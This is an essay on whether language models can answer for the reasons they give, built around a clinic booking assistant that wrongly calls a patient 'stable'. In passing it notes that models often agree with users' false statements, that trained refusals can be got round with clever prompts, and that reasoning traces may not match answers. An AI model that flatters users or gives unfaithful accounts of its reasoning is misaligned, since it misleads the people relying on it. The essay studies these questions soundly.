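# Whether a language model can be answerable for the reasons it gives

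## The question and how a language model comes to state a reason

A person is answerable for an action when it is fitting to ask them "why did you do that?" and expect a justification. Philosophers and lawyers developed this idea for human beings, who usually know what they are doing when they give a reason and can usually be questioned later if the reason turns out to be bad. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give reasons too, often fluently and persuasively. Philosophers disagree about whether a model can be answerable for those reasons. If it cannot, someone else may have to answer for them, most obviously the company that trained the model (the developer) or the organisation that put it into public use (the deployer).

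Suppose a clinic, the deployer, handles its bookings through an automated assistant that runs on another company's model. Two patients want the only appointment free this afternoon, and the assistant books it for one of them. The other is an elderly man whose daughter wrote in on his behalf. When she asks why he missed out, she gets the reply that his condition is stable. She writes back that his records show he has worsened since Tuesday. Software of roughly this kind is already in use. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) reported complaints from UK patients that an AI "receptionist" could not understand them, which led some to skip the doctor.

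### What the daughter might be asking for

Her "why?" is ambiguous. She may be asking what caused the reply: which records the software loaded, whether Tuesday's entry was among them, and what the clinic's instructions were about priority. An engineer could find that out without settling whether the decision was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates causal from moral responsibility with a similar case, in which someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. The flip caused the explosion, but that doesn't settle whether the person is to blame for it.

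She may instead want a justification of the decision, a consideration that counts in favour of seeing the other patient first. How good a justification is doesn't depend on its source. If the other patient has chest pain, that is a reason to see them sooner, whether a doctor points it out or a leaflet in the waiting room lists it.

Or she may want someone to be answerable for the justification. That person would have to look at Tuesday's entry when she raises it, then either explain why the decision still holds or withdraw it. They could also be blamed if they had said "stable" without checking. A leaflet can't be answerable in this way, and the question is whether a language model can.

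Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, gives the example of coming home to find your parked car badly damaged and being told by a driver that he ran into it. You would not blame him straight away, but you would expect him to explain, and you could criticise him if he just shrugged and walked off. He might offer a justification, that steering into your car was the only way to miss a small boy who had run into the road. Or he might offer an excuse, that the steering failed in a car he had maintained conscientiously. Either answer can avert blame, but in giving it he admits that the damage is his to answer for. A driver who had lost consciousness in an unforeseeable fit would instead be denying that he acted at all. In the clinic's reply, the word "stable" serves as the justification, as the small boy does in the driver's story. It is unclear whether anyone, by that reply, has admitted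 to having something to answer for.

Answerability is being someone who can fittingly be asked "why did you do that?" and expected to give a justification. Philosophers disagree about what makes the question fitting. Accountability is being open to demands, blame or sanction from someone entitled to impose them. Liability is the legal duty to bear the cost of a harm, and it can exist without anyone giving reasons, as when an insurer pays for the car without asking about the boy. Duff uses "liability" more broadly, to cover exposure to blame as well as to conviction, but exposure to blame counts as accountability here. It also matters who is asking. Duff (2007), in *Answering for Crime*, treats responsibility as a relation to those with the standing, meaning the authority, to call one to account. The daughter plausibly has standing to ask about her father's appointment, while a stranger who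 came across the clinic's booking log probably does not.

### How the reply came about

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numerical values called weights. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how training sets those values in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Developers first adjust the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an internet-scale collection of text. They then tune it on sample conversations, and after that on responses that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The weights usually stay fixed once the clinic's assistant is in service. The daughter's correction becomes part of her conversation but does not change the weights, so the next family to write in will use the same model unless the developer has since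 trained a new version on exchanges like hers.

Text comes out one token at a time. From everything in the conversation so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token,

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

and the surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again. At the clinic "everything so far" includes text the daughter never sees, such as the clinic's instructions and whatever patient records the software has pasted in. Suppose that after the words "your father's condition is" the model gives "stable" a probability of 0.7 and "unchanged" a probability of 0.2. If the software picks at random according to those odds, most runs will yield "stable" and some will not, and the rest of the reply will build on whichever word came up.

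Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, separates the bare model from the conversational agent that programmers build from it. The bare model is only the function, and it has no behaviour until someone embeds it in a larger system. The agent is the model plus a loop that keeps drawing words and a second loop that takes turns with the user. The daughter is dealing with an agent in this sense, inside a booking system that can also act on the clinic's calendar.

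The fact that a language model predicts tokens is not specific enough to show that it cannot give reasons. Millière and Buckner call this sort of inference the redescription fallacy. It leaves out the later tuning, which optimises the model for more than prediction, and it treats the objective a system was trained on as a complete description of what the system does. Shanahan wrote the 2024 note largely to disown the "just a token predictor" argument, which some readers thought his earlier paper was making.

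The tuning also gives the replies a recognisable character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On their account, a user mostly interacts with this character, much as a reader might with someone in a story, and the character is a very different kind of thing from the model that generates it. They are unsure how complete the account is. But it complicates the daughter's position, because "The AI told me he was stable" could refer to the weights, the character or the clinic's product as a whole, which last for different lengths of time.

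Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is working text that comes before the answer. The daughter might have trouble getting access to the trace if she hoped to find the real reason there. According to *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, no setting returns the raw trace. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer models they get no readable text from the trace unless they ask for it. Anthropic also warns that several of these models may refuse a request to set out their internal reasoning in the reply. If the clinic's assistant ran on one of these models, the clinic could not read the full trace either.

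Reading the trace might not help much. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that a trace's logical validity can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. If the daughter instead asks the assistant to explain itself, she receives a self-explanation, which is new text that the model generates in the same way as the first reply, with that reply now part of its input.

A model carries nothing over from one conversation to another unless the product supplies it, for instance by saving notes and inserting them next time. Even within a single conversation, the continuity comes from outside the model. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the standard interface as stateless, which means that the customer's software sends the whole conversation again with every request. A newer option, still in beta, keeps the conversation on Anthropic's side, but it expires five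 minutes after the last request. The customer can also write the earlier "assistant" messages, so they may not have come from the model. The clinic's files may therefore hold the only record that the word "stable" was sent. If the daughter comes back next week and the software loads nothing, the model has no earlier statement in front of it to defend or withdraw. If the software loads an altered version, the model will continue from words it never produced.

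### The argument

*Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, an online forum post, observes that before language models, anything that could reason in words could also answer for what it said, so people had little reason to ask whether the first ability guarantees the second. It adds that when people talk about what a model "wants" or "knows", they assume without checking that there is someone who can answer for what the model says. The argument that there is no such someone, and that the companies must therefore answer, has six steps.

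1. To give a person a reason is to take on a commitment that the person may challenge.
2. Only something that reasons can move, that can recognise another's standing, that lasts long enough and that others can sanction is able to take on such a commitment.
3. A language model lacks at least one of these features.
4. So a language model states reasons without giving them.
5. Where people rely on such reasons, someone must answer for them.
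6. So the developer or the deployer must answer.

The opening premise draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom. As Muhammad summarizes his view in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, someone who gives a reason takes on commitments, can lose the right to them when they conflict with something else, and must accept the consequences of how they repair or withdraw what they said. A human receptionist who had said "stable" would have to address the conflict with "worse since Tuesday". Muhammad applies the same standard to a short answer from Claude on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and asks whether the model is doing what Brandom describes or only producing "reason-shaped prose".

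For this to work, the receptionist has to meet the four conditions in step 2. Tuesday's entry must be able to change her mind, or the challenge is pointless. She must treat the daughter as someone with a claim to a reply. She must have something to lose if she was careless. And she must persist. Milco, in *Deontic Scorekeeping, Commitment Laundering, and the Ring of Gyges*, imagines a person who constantly forgets new commitments, and argues that such a person could not keep up with the exchange of reasons.

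The argument looks hard to resist because step 3 needs only one missing feature, so anyone defending the model has to show that it meets all four conditions. A commenter on the forum post names several failures, including that models cannot make amends, cannot suffer penalties and have no ongoing existence as a coherent thing. But the argument also requires every condition in step 2 to be strictly necessary. A philosopher who thinks that people can bind themselves without any threat of sanction will not accept that a model falls short because it has nothing to lose.

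Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a similar argument, but about moral responsibility in general. Keshet argues that responsibility requires an agent who can bear commitments, that such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take its actions as its own, and that language models have neither. Intrinsic intentionality means having states that are about something for the agent itself; a thermometer's "22°C" is about the temperature only for the people who read it. Part of the support for this argument is weak, because Keshet's account of training covers next-token prediction and leaves out the later tuning, which is the omission Millière and Buckner complain of. Keshet gives better support with a claim about behaviour that experiments can check. A model may assert in one context that people ought to keep their promises and in another produce a justification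 for breaking them, and Keshet holds that it has no capacity to reconcile the two or to treat either as binding.

On the other side, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that an AI system can be an accountable agent if its commitments to the relevant norms are strong enough. The test is whether the system adapts its cognitive strategy when its internal constraints change, so that it keeps making the best use of its resources in pursuing a goal. This test has the advantage of being measurable, but even a booking system's strong commitment to fair triage would not settle whether it owed the daughter a reply.

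If the first three steps are true, step 4 follows. Step 5 is a separate moral claim about what people are due when they act on reasons that came from a machine, and it does not follow from the earlier steps. Someone could accept that the model gave the daughter no reason and still deny that anybody else owes her one. Step 6 needs the further assumption that the developer or the deployer is able to answer. Keshet leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions, but the numbered premises establish only that the model does not bear it. Without the extra assumption, there could be a responsibility gap, where someone ought to bear responsibility but nobody fits the conditions. The thesis *Unowned Reasons* uses the term "answerability theater" for what can fill such a gap, when the signatures and procedures survive but nobody can defend the reasons.

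The clinic could easily end up in that position. Its manager never compared the two patients and may have at most a summary of the trace. The developer has probably never seen the father's records. One way around this would be to treat the assistant's words as the clinic's own from the start, as people sometimes do with a spokesman's. Otherwise, the manager can still call the daughter, open the file, find Tuesday's entry and decide again who should get the appointment. The manager would then answer to the daughter for the new decision, but it is less clear that anyone would answer to her for the old one.

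## When it is fitting to ask someone for their reasons

If the clinic's manager opens the file and decides again, the daughter can sensibly ask why the manager decided that way, because the decision will depend on what the manager thinks is a good reason for seeing one patient before another. The philosophers T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith base an account of moral responsibility on that kind of dependence. Their account bears on the first condition in step 2 of the argument, that anything that takes on a commitment by giving reasons must be able to be moved by reasons.

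Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, holds that people are responsible for whatever is rationally connected to their evaluative judgments, meaning their judgments about what counts as a reason for what. Nobody can sensibly ask Smith to justify her height or her heartbeat, only to explain them. But the account covers beliefs, fears and failures to notice things as well as deliberate actions. Suppose a human receptionist skims past Tuesday's entry because she doesn't think old men's complaints are worth reading twice. She never decided to miss it, but the oversight reflects her view of what matters, so the daughter can ask her to defend that view.

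Smith adds that people need only be open to such demands in principle, even if nobody is in a position to make them, or if the person has forgotten her reasons or never consciously thought about them. So keeping no memory of last week's conversation does not by itself put a model outside Smith's account. The model would fall outside it if the word "stable" had never reflected a judgment about reasons. Scanlon held a similar view in 1998 but has since changed it. On Smith's reading, his 2008 book no longer ties moral appraisal to even an implicit demand for justification.

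*Answerability without Answers* (Hubbs, 2013) calls this approach rationalist and illustrates it with the example of a destroyed couch. If your new puppy destroys your couch, you can get angry, scold the puppy and train it to leave the furniture alone, but it makes no sense to demand that it justify itself. It usually does make sense to demand a justification from Hubbs if he destroys your couch.

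Hubbs's main point is that people can be answerable without having an answer. A petty thief who says "I just felt like it" offers no justification, but he accepts that the question of why he stole applies to him. Since he can't defend the theft, he has to disavow it, and by then he can only do that by admitting that it was wrong.

The clinic's assistant is close to the opposite case. It will produce an answer whenever the daughter asks, often a good one, but that doesn't settle whether it is answerable. In Hubbs's example, a friend asks why you keep sneezing, and you might say that sneezing evolved to keep out pathogens. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't justify your sneezing, because no thought of the benefit directed it. Similarly, the assistant could write that urgent cases come first, but this would justify the booking in Hubbs's sense only if urgency had directed the booking.

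Hubbs also borrows a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, about a man who pumps water into a house without knowing that someone has poisoned the water. It would be wrong to insist that he justify pumping poison, though he may have to justify his ignorance. If the booking software never loaded Tuesday's entry, the assistant is at best in the same position as this man. The daughter would do better to ask whoever decided which records the software loads.

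### Reasons without concern for others

Smith's article replies to Shoemaker (2011), which has the same main title. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* argues that responsibility takes three forms, and that theories like Scanlon's confuse attributability with answerability and overlook the importance of accountability. Attributability concerns what an action or attitude shows about someone's character, while answerability concerns the person's judgments about reasons. Accountability concerns the person's regard for others and exposes the person to sanctions, which for Shoemaker include angry reproach as well as punishment.

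Shoemaker distinguishes character from judgment with the example of a mother who thinks her son, a serial killer, is worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Her care reveals a lot about her, but Shoemaker thinks it would be pointless to ask her to justify it. Smith doubts that she cares for no reason. A mother who gave the boy up at birth would probably not feel the same care, which suggests that it responds to their shared history. Hubbs thinks the mother is answerable even if she has no reason, because she can still admit that she ought not to care.

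Shoemaker illustrates the difference between answerability and accountability with a married couple, George and Martha. In one story, George buys Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary, despite her hints, and she quietly gives up on him. In another, he has several affairs and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker says George is answerable in the first story and accountable in the second. Smith replies that the affairs are simply worse. If Martha had lost her temper over the flowers, nothing about George would have changed, so her reaction can't determine which kind of responsibility he bears. Smith concludes that disappointment, resentment and open reproach lie on one continuum, and all presuppose answerability.

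That is a good reply about George, but he can both judge reasons and care about his wife, so his case can't show what follows when someone has only one of these capacities. Shoemaker's test case is the psychopath, which in this debate means someone who can explain what he does but is largely unmoved by other people's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Shoemaker among those who think that blameworthy disrespect requires an ability to understand the norms one is violating. On this view, a psychopath could have to answer for his reasons without being accountable for the disrespect. Meyer (2016) also uses the psychopath to argue that a person can be responsible in one way and not in another. Scanlon, by contrast, does not accept as an excuse that someone could not be expected to see that he was doing wrong. A psychopath who treats someone's pain as no reason to stop has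 still made a judgment about reasons, which others can criticise.

Suppose that the clinic's assistant can weigh reasons but has no concern for anyone. If Shoemaker is right, the daughter could ask it why it chose the other patient and assess its reasons, but it would be a mistake to resent it. This would weaken step 2 of the argument, because openness to sanction would be a condition of accountability, and a model could be answerable without it. Smith's view allows no such middle position. If the booking reflects the assistant's own judgment about reasons, the daughter may resent it as she would resent a receptionist. If it doesn't, she can only take what P. F. Strawson called the objective attitude and regard the assistant as a thing to manage or train. The philosopher Stephen Darwall holds that she would also need authority over whoever she resents, but that is a separate question.

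### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Both views need a way to tell whether conduct depends on reasons. The most influential account, by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, has two parts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to act on them. Recognition must extend to some moral reasons and follow an understandable pattern, so that someone who accepts one reason as sufficient also accepts a stronger one. If the assistant moves patients up the list for mild chest pain, it should do the same for severe chest pain.

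One of these capacities can be present without the other. Suppose the daughter quotes Tuesday's entry, and the assistant replies that her father's decline is a good reason to see him today but doesn't change the booking. The assistant would then show receptivity, at least in the text, without reactivity. If instead it moved a patient up whenever the word "worse" appeared, even in "no worse than last week", it would be reacting to the word and not to a reason.

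Fischer and Ravizza ask whether the process that led to an action responds to reasons, which differs slightly from asking whether the person could have acted otherwise. The booking software could have a hidden rule that would have forced the same booking if the assistant had tried to make another, but that was never triggered. The other patient would then have got the appointment whatever the father's file said, yet the process that actually made the booking might be quite sensitive to the file. With a language model, the answer also depends on how much counts as part of the process. The same weights might respond well to Tuesday's entry when they receive it, while the clinic's product does not because it loads records only up to Monday.

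Responsiveness to reasons may also come in degrees. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson 2012) extends Fischer and Ravizza's account to explain why we hold some people more responsible than others. A model that responds to reasons inconsistently might then fall somewhere between the puppy and Hubbs.

People are not born with this capacity, and Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit argue that holding people responsible helps to create it. A child whose parents treat her as able to explain herself gradually becomes able to, and adults keep the capacity partly because they expect others to ask for their reasons. *Scaffolding Agency* (McGeer 2018) calls this account proleptic, because the treatment comes before the capacity it supports. Developers similarly tune models on people's reactions to the models' replies, but reactions can change behaviour without creating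 this capacity, as when someone scolds a puppy. A child learns partly by grasping that someone is asking her to do better, and why, and a ranking of two replies probably does not convey that. The daughter's complaint does give a reason, but it does not change the model's weights.

In 1930 the philosopher Moritz Schlick argued more bluntly that asking who is responsible just means asking where to apply a motive so that behaviour improves. By that standard the daughter should complain to the clinic or the developer, since either could change how the assistant treats the next family. R. Jay Wallace objects that such views leave out how blame is directed at a particular person for a wrong already done. Schlick's view gives the daughter a good reason to complain to the companies, but it doesn't show that they owe her an answer for the word "stable".

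### Sampling and choosing

Keshet thinks that language models do not respond to reasons at all. In Keshet's view, they lack intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take their actions as their own, which together amount to the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.

Keshet's idea of responsibility is close to Hubbs's, since Keshet takes responsible agents to be those who can justify or repudiate what they do. The demand that agents take their actions as their own is harder to accept. If it means that agents must reflect on their actions, the receptionist would not be responsible for skimming past Tuesday's entry. Hieronymi (2013), in *Reflection and Responsibility*, argues that grounding responsibility in self-awareness is a mistake, because it treats our control over ourselves like control over ordinary objects.

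Keshet says that a free action is one done for reasons and owned by the agent, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. So a model isn't free just because it can give different replies to the same prompt. This seems right, since a receptionist who booked patients by rolling dice would not be exercising judgment with each roll. But an output produced partly by chance may still depend on reasons.

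Suppose that a single token settles whether the assistant moves the booking to the father or keeps it as it is. Let d be the score the network gives to "move" minus the score it gives to "keep". If these are the only two options, the software turns the scores into a probability like this:

P(move) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

T is the temperature, which sets how much randomness the software allows. Suppose d is −2 when the file lacks Tuesday's entry and +2 when the file includes it.

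| Temperature | P(move) without the entry | P(move) with the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Chance affects every run, but at each of these settings the entry makes the father much more likely to get the appointment. The software can also remove chance by always taking the token with the higher score. Keshet would still say that the model had not chosen anything, so the argument can't depend on sampling.

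Sampling makes it harder to say that the model owns its output. At a temperature of 1, about one run in eight would leave the booking unchanged even with Tuesday's entry in the file. If the father gets one of those runs, it seems odd to treat the result as the model's judgment when the same file usually leads to the opposite. People make slips too, but a receptionist who notices hers will usually correct it, and experiments can test whether models correct theirs when challenged.

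A model's answer can depend on Tuesday's entry without the model treating that entry as a reason, just as a thermostat's behaviour depends on the temperature without the thermostat treating it as a reason. Keshet says that statistical correlations govern what models do, and that models do not recognise reasons as reasons. But a system governed by correlations could still recognise reasons if the correlations it learned were what enabled it to do so, much as patterns of firing neurons might be in people. If a model showed Fischer and Ravizza's pattern across a wide range of cases, Keshet would have to say that the pattern is not enough without intrinsic intentionality. Keshet does say something like this in reply to functionalists, who define mental states by the causal roles they play.

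The argument then depends on intrinsic intentionality. Keshet argues that a model trained only on text learns how words relate to each other but has no contact with what they are about. Many current models also take in images or sound, but Keshet cites evidence that they rely too heavily on text, which better training might fix. Keshet allows that a physical system could have intrinsic intentionality, so the argument does not rule out brains. But Keshet takes no position on what intrinsic intentionality consists of, which makes it hard to check whether a model has it.

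### Optimisation and norms

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) aims to prove the more general claim that no system that works entirely by optimisation can respond to norms. Sarma holds that a rule such as "do not output X" covers only what it lists, whereas a norm such as "do not assert things without enough evidence" applies even in situations nobody foresaw.

Sarma argues that anything governed by norms must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit could justify crossing them, and must have an alarm that halts its processing when it is about to cross one. The alarm can't work by reasoning, because it would then rely on the capacity it is there to check and would need another alarm to check it, and so on without end.

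According to Sarma, the way developers tune language models rules out both. Developers use people's rankings to train a second network that gives each text a single score, then adjust the model to produce texts that score highly. Because that score combines accuracy and user satisfaction, enough satisfaction can outweigh any inaccuracy. And a system that always picks its highest-scoring option never halts, because when one option scores badly it moves to the next best.

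Scoring accuracy and user satisfaction on a shared scale does not by itself mean that one can be traded for the other. Suppose that an accurate answer earns 100 points, an inaccurate one earns none, and either can earn up to 10 more for satisfying the user. No amount of satisfaction can then make up for a known falsehood. Sarma's example produces a trade-off only because it lets satisfaction reach 101. Uncertainty can also produce trade-offs. An answer that has a 95 per cent chance of being accurate and pleases the user completely has an expected score of 95 + 10 = 105, which beats the 104 of an answer that is certainly accurate but earns only 4 points for satisfaction. But a conscientious receptionist also accepts a small risk of error whenever she speaks, and nobody concludes from this that she isn't governed by norms.

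Sarma also points out that models often agree with users' false statements, and that people can get round their trained refusals with cleverly worded prompts. This is good evidence that training has often failed to produce firm boundaries, but much weaker evidence that it never could.

The alarm raises a further difficulty. Sarma compares it to the pain that makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove, but a puppy would pull its paw away too. Sarma does require the alarm to respond to a breach of a norm, and a burn breaches no norm. Yet noticing that one has too little evidence to call a patient "stable" would normally require thinking about the evidence, and Sarma has ruled out reasoning for the alarm.

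The same argument might exclude people. Evolution shaped human brains by selecting for reproductive success, and some neuroscientists think that brains constantly work to reduce errors in their predictions. Sarma replies that evolution built mechanisms that now run on their own logic, without tracking reproductive success from moment to moment. But something similar is true of a trained model. The ratings helped to set its weights, but when the daughter writes in, the model doesn't need to compute a rating. It computes probabilities from its weights and the text it is given. Even software that always picks the most probable token is maximising probability, not the rating.

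Sarma says that theorists can describe any behaviour, even self-sacrifice, as a way of reducing prediction error, and that this shows only how flexible the language of optimisation is. If so, calling a language model an optimiser doesn't show much either. Sarma also says that demanding empirical proof of the alarm before accepting the argument treats governance by norms as impossible. But someone can be confident that people follow norms and still doubt that they use this alarm to do it.

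Sarma concludes that since a model cannot be accountable, all accountability falls on the designers, deployers and operators, and that the responsibility gap is a "mirage". But people who worry about responsibility gaps usually accept that the machine is not responsible. They worry because the humans involved may not have been able to predict or control what it did. The clinic's manager, who never compared the two patients, could still be in that position.

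## Reasons as demands one person may make of another

Darwall's view that the daughter needs authority over anyone she resents is part of a larger theory from his 2006 book *The Second-Person Standpoint*. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall (2007) restates the theory for lawyers. He begins with someone standing on your foot and compares two ways of giving him a reason to move.

Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You could get him to see that you are in pain. If he sympathises, he will think of the pain as something bad that ought to stop. That is a reason for anyone who could stop it, and he is in the best position to do so. This reason doesn't depend on your authority, and you might not even need to speak to him, since a whimper could be enough. You could instead demand that he get off. He can sensibly accept the demand as a reason only if he accepts that you have the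 authority to make it, and then he must also accept that you may complain if he stays where he is. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, one that exists only because one party has the authority to demand something of another.

In the clinic, the daughter's news about Tuesday is like the whimper. Her father's decline is a reason for anyone who controls the calendar to give him an earlier appointment, and would be just as good a reason if a nurse had noticed it in the file. Her "why?" is more like the demand. Provided she is entitled to ask, her asking gives the clinic a reason to explain itself to her in particular, which her father's health does not.

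Sometimes people have to establish that entitlement first. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Darwall used the interview itself as an example. The questions gave him a reason to answer, but Marshall had no standing to ask so many until Darwall accepted his invitation to take part. The clinic arguably gave the daughter similar standing when it invited families to write in.

Darwall defines authority, valid demands, accountability and second-personal reasons in terms of one another. The daughter has authority over the clinic if her valid demands give the clinic second-personal reasons to comply and the clinic is responsible to her for complying. A demand is valid if it falls within that authority. The clinic is accountable to her if she has the authority to make some valid demand of it. A second-personal reason is one that comes from a valid demand.

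Because each notion involves the others, Darwall concludes that none of them can be derived from premises that leave them all out. Triage might improve if clinics explained themselves to families, but that alone does not give the daughter the authority to demand an explanation. Schlick's view has this gap between benefit and authority. Likewise, experiments might show that a language model has the abilities accountability requires, but they could not show by themselves that it owes anybody an answer.

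Darwall also imagines a man who takes great care not to step on other people's feet. He treats the rule against doing so as the weightiest reason there could be, but denies that he is accountable to anyone, even God, for following it. He cannot consistently think that anyone has a right to this care. The booking assistant could be like him, following the clinic's triage rules perfectly without treating any patient as entitled to fair treatment.

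The theory also raises some difficulty for step 1 of the argument, which says that anyone who gives a person a reason takes on a commitment that the person may challenge. Darwall points out that people ought to reason logically, but that nobody normally has the standing to demand this of anyone else. People gain that standing when they take on a shared task, such as working out together what to believe. So the daughter's right to challenge a bad reason must come partly from her relationship with whoever gave it. Step 1 can still hold if addressing a reason to someone is enough to begin a shared task, but its defenders need to state that assumption.

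### What the other party must be able to do

You can advise someone to take her medicine without supposing that she could ever understand why she should, and the advice is good if the medicine would help her. Darwall thinks demands are different, because it makes no sense to hold someone responsible for acting on a reason that she couldn't appreciate even when you pointed it out. The person you make a demand of must be able to recognise your authority, comply because of it, and hold herself responsible, which Darwall calls second-personal competence. Korsgaard, in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, her commentary on Darwall's book, notes that anyone who expects a demand to give another person a reason supposes that she has the authority to bind him.

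The requirement holds even when one person outranks the other. A sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups has an authority that he lacks. But if she would blame him for refusing, she must think he could see for himself that he was to blame. That gives him the authority to hold himself to the order, and to that extent they are equals. If he does the push-ups only because she has threatened him with detention, he is acting for the wrong kind of reason, even if she is entitled to detain him.

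Suppose the daughter writes, "You must tell me who checked his file", and the assistant gives a full and courteous answer. It might have done so because it recognised her authority, because the clinic's instructions call for courtesy, or because people rated courteous replies highly during training. She couldn't tell which from her screen. She could learn a little by having a stranger send the same message. If the stranger got the same answer, her authority probably made no difference to the first one. But a different answer wouldn't prove that the assistant had recognised her authority, since a password check also distinguishes relatives from strangers.

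The assistant would provide stronger evidence if it held itself to the demand when nobody was pressing it. For example, it might come across Tuesday's entry while handling another booking and write to the daughter to say that "stable" had been wrong and that she should have had a better answer, as a conscientious receptionist would. The assistant might never have the chance to do this, because the clinic's software may run the model only when someone writes in.

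### Justifying a decision to the people it affects

Darwall holds that any genuine authority must be justifiable to the people under it. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas has a stricter view of what this justification involves. You can apply Kant's test of a moral principle alone, by asking whether you could will that everyone act on it. Habermas objects that someone who applies the test alone will see other people's interests from his own point of view. He argues that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as participants in a discussion, where they can speak for themselves.

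The clinic's manager might decide that stable patients should wait, confident that any family would accept the rule. But the daughter may know that her father plays down his symptoms to strangers, so "stable" in his file means very little. The manager could not discover this by thinking harder about the file, and neither could the assistant. Even if its reasoning trace listed every objection it predicted from her, with a good reply to each, the assistant would still be justifying the decision alone in Habermas's sense. Habermas was writing about general norms, and a clinic can't discuss every appointment with families, but it could consult them about the rule and give them a way to contest a booking.

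Rainer Forst, who studied under Habermas, argues that every person has a basic right to justification. Nobody may subject others to rules or treatment without being able to justify it to them with reasons that are reciprocal and general. Reciprocity means that people may not claim for themselves what they refuse to others, or assume that others share their values. If the manager would not let their own parent wait on the basis of an unread file, they can't expect the daughter to accept it. Generality means that nobody's objections may be left out. A booking system might suit everyone who is comfortable typing to a chatbot, but the clinic would still have to hear from the patients who aren't.

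Step 5 of the argument says that when people rely on a machine's reasons, someone must answer for them. Forst's view gives this step a different basis. The father may never have relied on the word "stable", but he lost the appointment. For Forst, that loss is enough to give him a claim to a justification, whatever produced the decision. The clinic owes him that justification even if the assistant cannot.

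### The argument from respect

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that current language models cannot take part in cooperative conversation. He starts from Paul Grice's idea that people in conversation normally work together, each trying to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear for a shared purpose. Almotahari thinks this cooperation requires discursive respect, which is a disposition to give proper weight to your partner's conversational goal when you decide what to say, and to act accordingly.

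A model tuned to give relevant and accurate answers seems to come fairly close to meeting that definition. Almotahari reaches the opposite conclusion by considering what we would owe such a model. He says that someone who benefits from a partner's respect in a project that depends on cooperation, but gives none back, is "mooching".

1. If a model had discursive respect for us, we would owe it the same in return.
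2. We owe it nothing of the sort.
3. So it has no discursive respect for us.

For the second premise, Almotahari argues that you owe a friend an explanation or an apology if you walk off while they are mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is replying. Some people tell him they feel they should be polite to chatbots. He compares them to players who feel uncomfortable when a video game rewards cruelty to a virtual dog, even though they know there is no dog.

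Almotahari concludes that models cannot make assertions, a term he reserves for speech in which someone passes on knowledge by giving their word. He allows that people may learn from models in another way, perhaps as they do from a reliable clock or as monkeys do from each other's calls. If the system were reliable enough, the daughter might then learn from the word "stable" how her father was, but nobody would have given her their word. This is close to step 4, according to which the model states reasons without giving them.

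Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller raise a difficulty for this view. An airport employee who announces a delay over a loudspeaker makes an assertion. If a computer makes the same announcement and passengers learn the same thing, why isn't that an assertion too? Almotahari answers that cooperation explains why we can take a person's word when conversation works as it should. If passengers learned that the employee didn't care whether they caught their flights, they would have less reason to believe the announcement, unless they had separate evidence that it was reliable. When a computer makes the announcement, they need such evidence from the start.

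Almotahari's example of the closed tab is weaker than it looks, because it also changes the medium. Nobody wrongs a colleague by giving up on an email halfway through. A lie would support the second premise better. If the daughter falsely told the assistant that her father had chest pain, she would wrong the clinic and the patient who lost the slot, but few people would say that she had also wronged the assistant.

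The first premise is less secure. Almotahari accepts that we can have discursive respect for very young children, pets and some disabled people without expecting it back. He says the more capable speaker acts as a caretaker, and the difference in ability makes the arrangement fair. But when the daughter talks with a capable model, the model may be the more capable speaker. By the same reasoning, it might have discursive respect for her without her owing it any. Almotahari could reply that she, unlike an infant, is able to return it. That seems right, but it means that the infant is excused because it is unable to return respect, and that a mere difference in ability would not be enough.

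He also suggests that we might owe something discursive respect because disrespect could harm it by making it "feel small". The argument from respect then depends on the separate claim that models have no interests to damage.

### Infants, animals and companies

Darwall and Almotahari both think that standing is mutual, at least between parties who can hold each other to account. A newborn can't demand or answer for anything, but a clinic that left her untreated would wrong her as well as her parents. If the father had advanced dementia, the clinic could wrong him in the same way. One response is that other people can make the claim for them, as the daughter does for her father. This explains who gets to complain, but it would be strange if his claim to decent treatment disappeared when he had nobody to speak for him.

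Animals raise a similar problem. Levine, in *Korsgaard on animals and ethics*, summarises Christine Korsgaard's disagreement with Kant about a man who shoots his dog. Korsgaard thinks the man wrongs the dog itself, which has desires and can fare well or badly. But the dog probably can't reflect on what it wants, so it has no part in making moral norms, and we don't blame it for acting like a dog.

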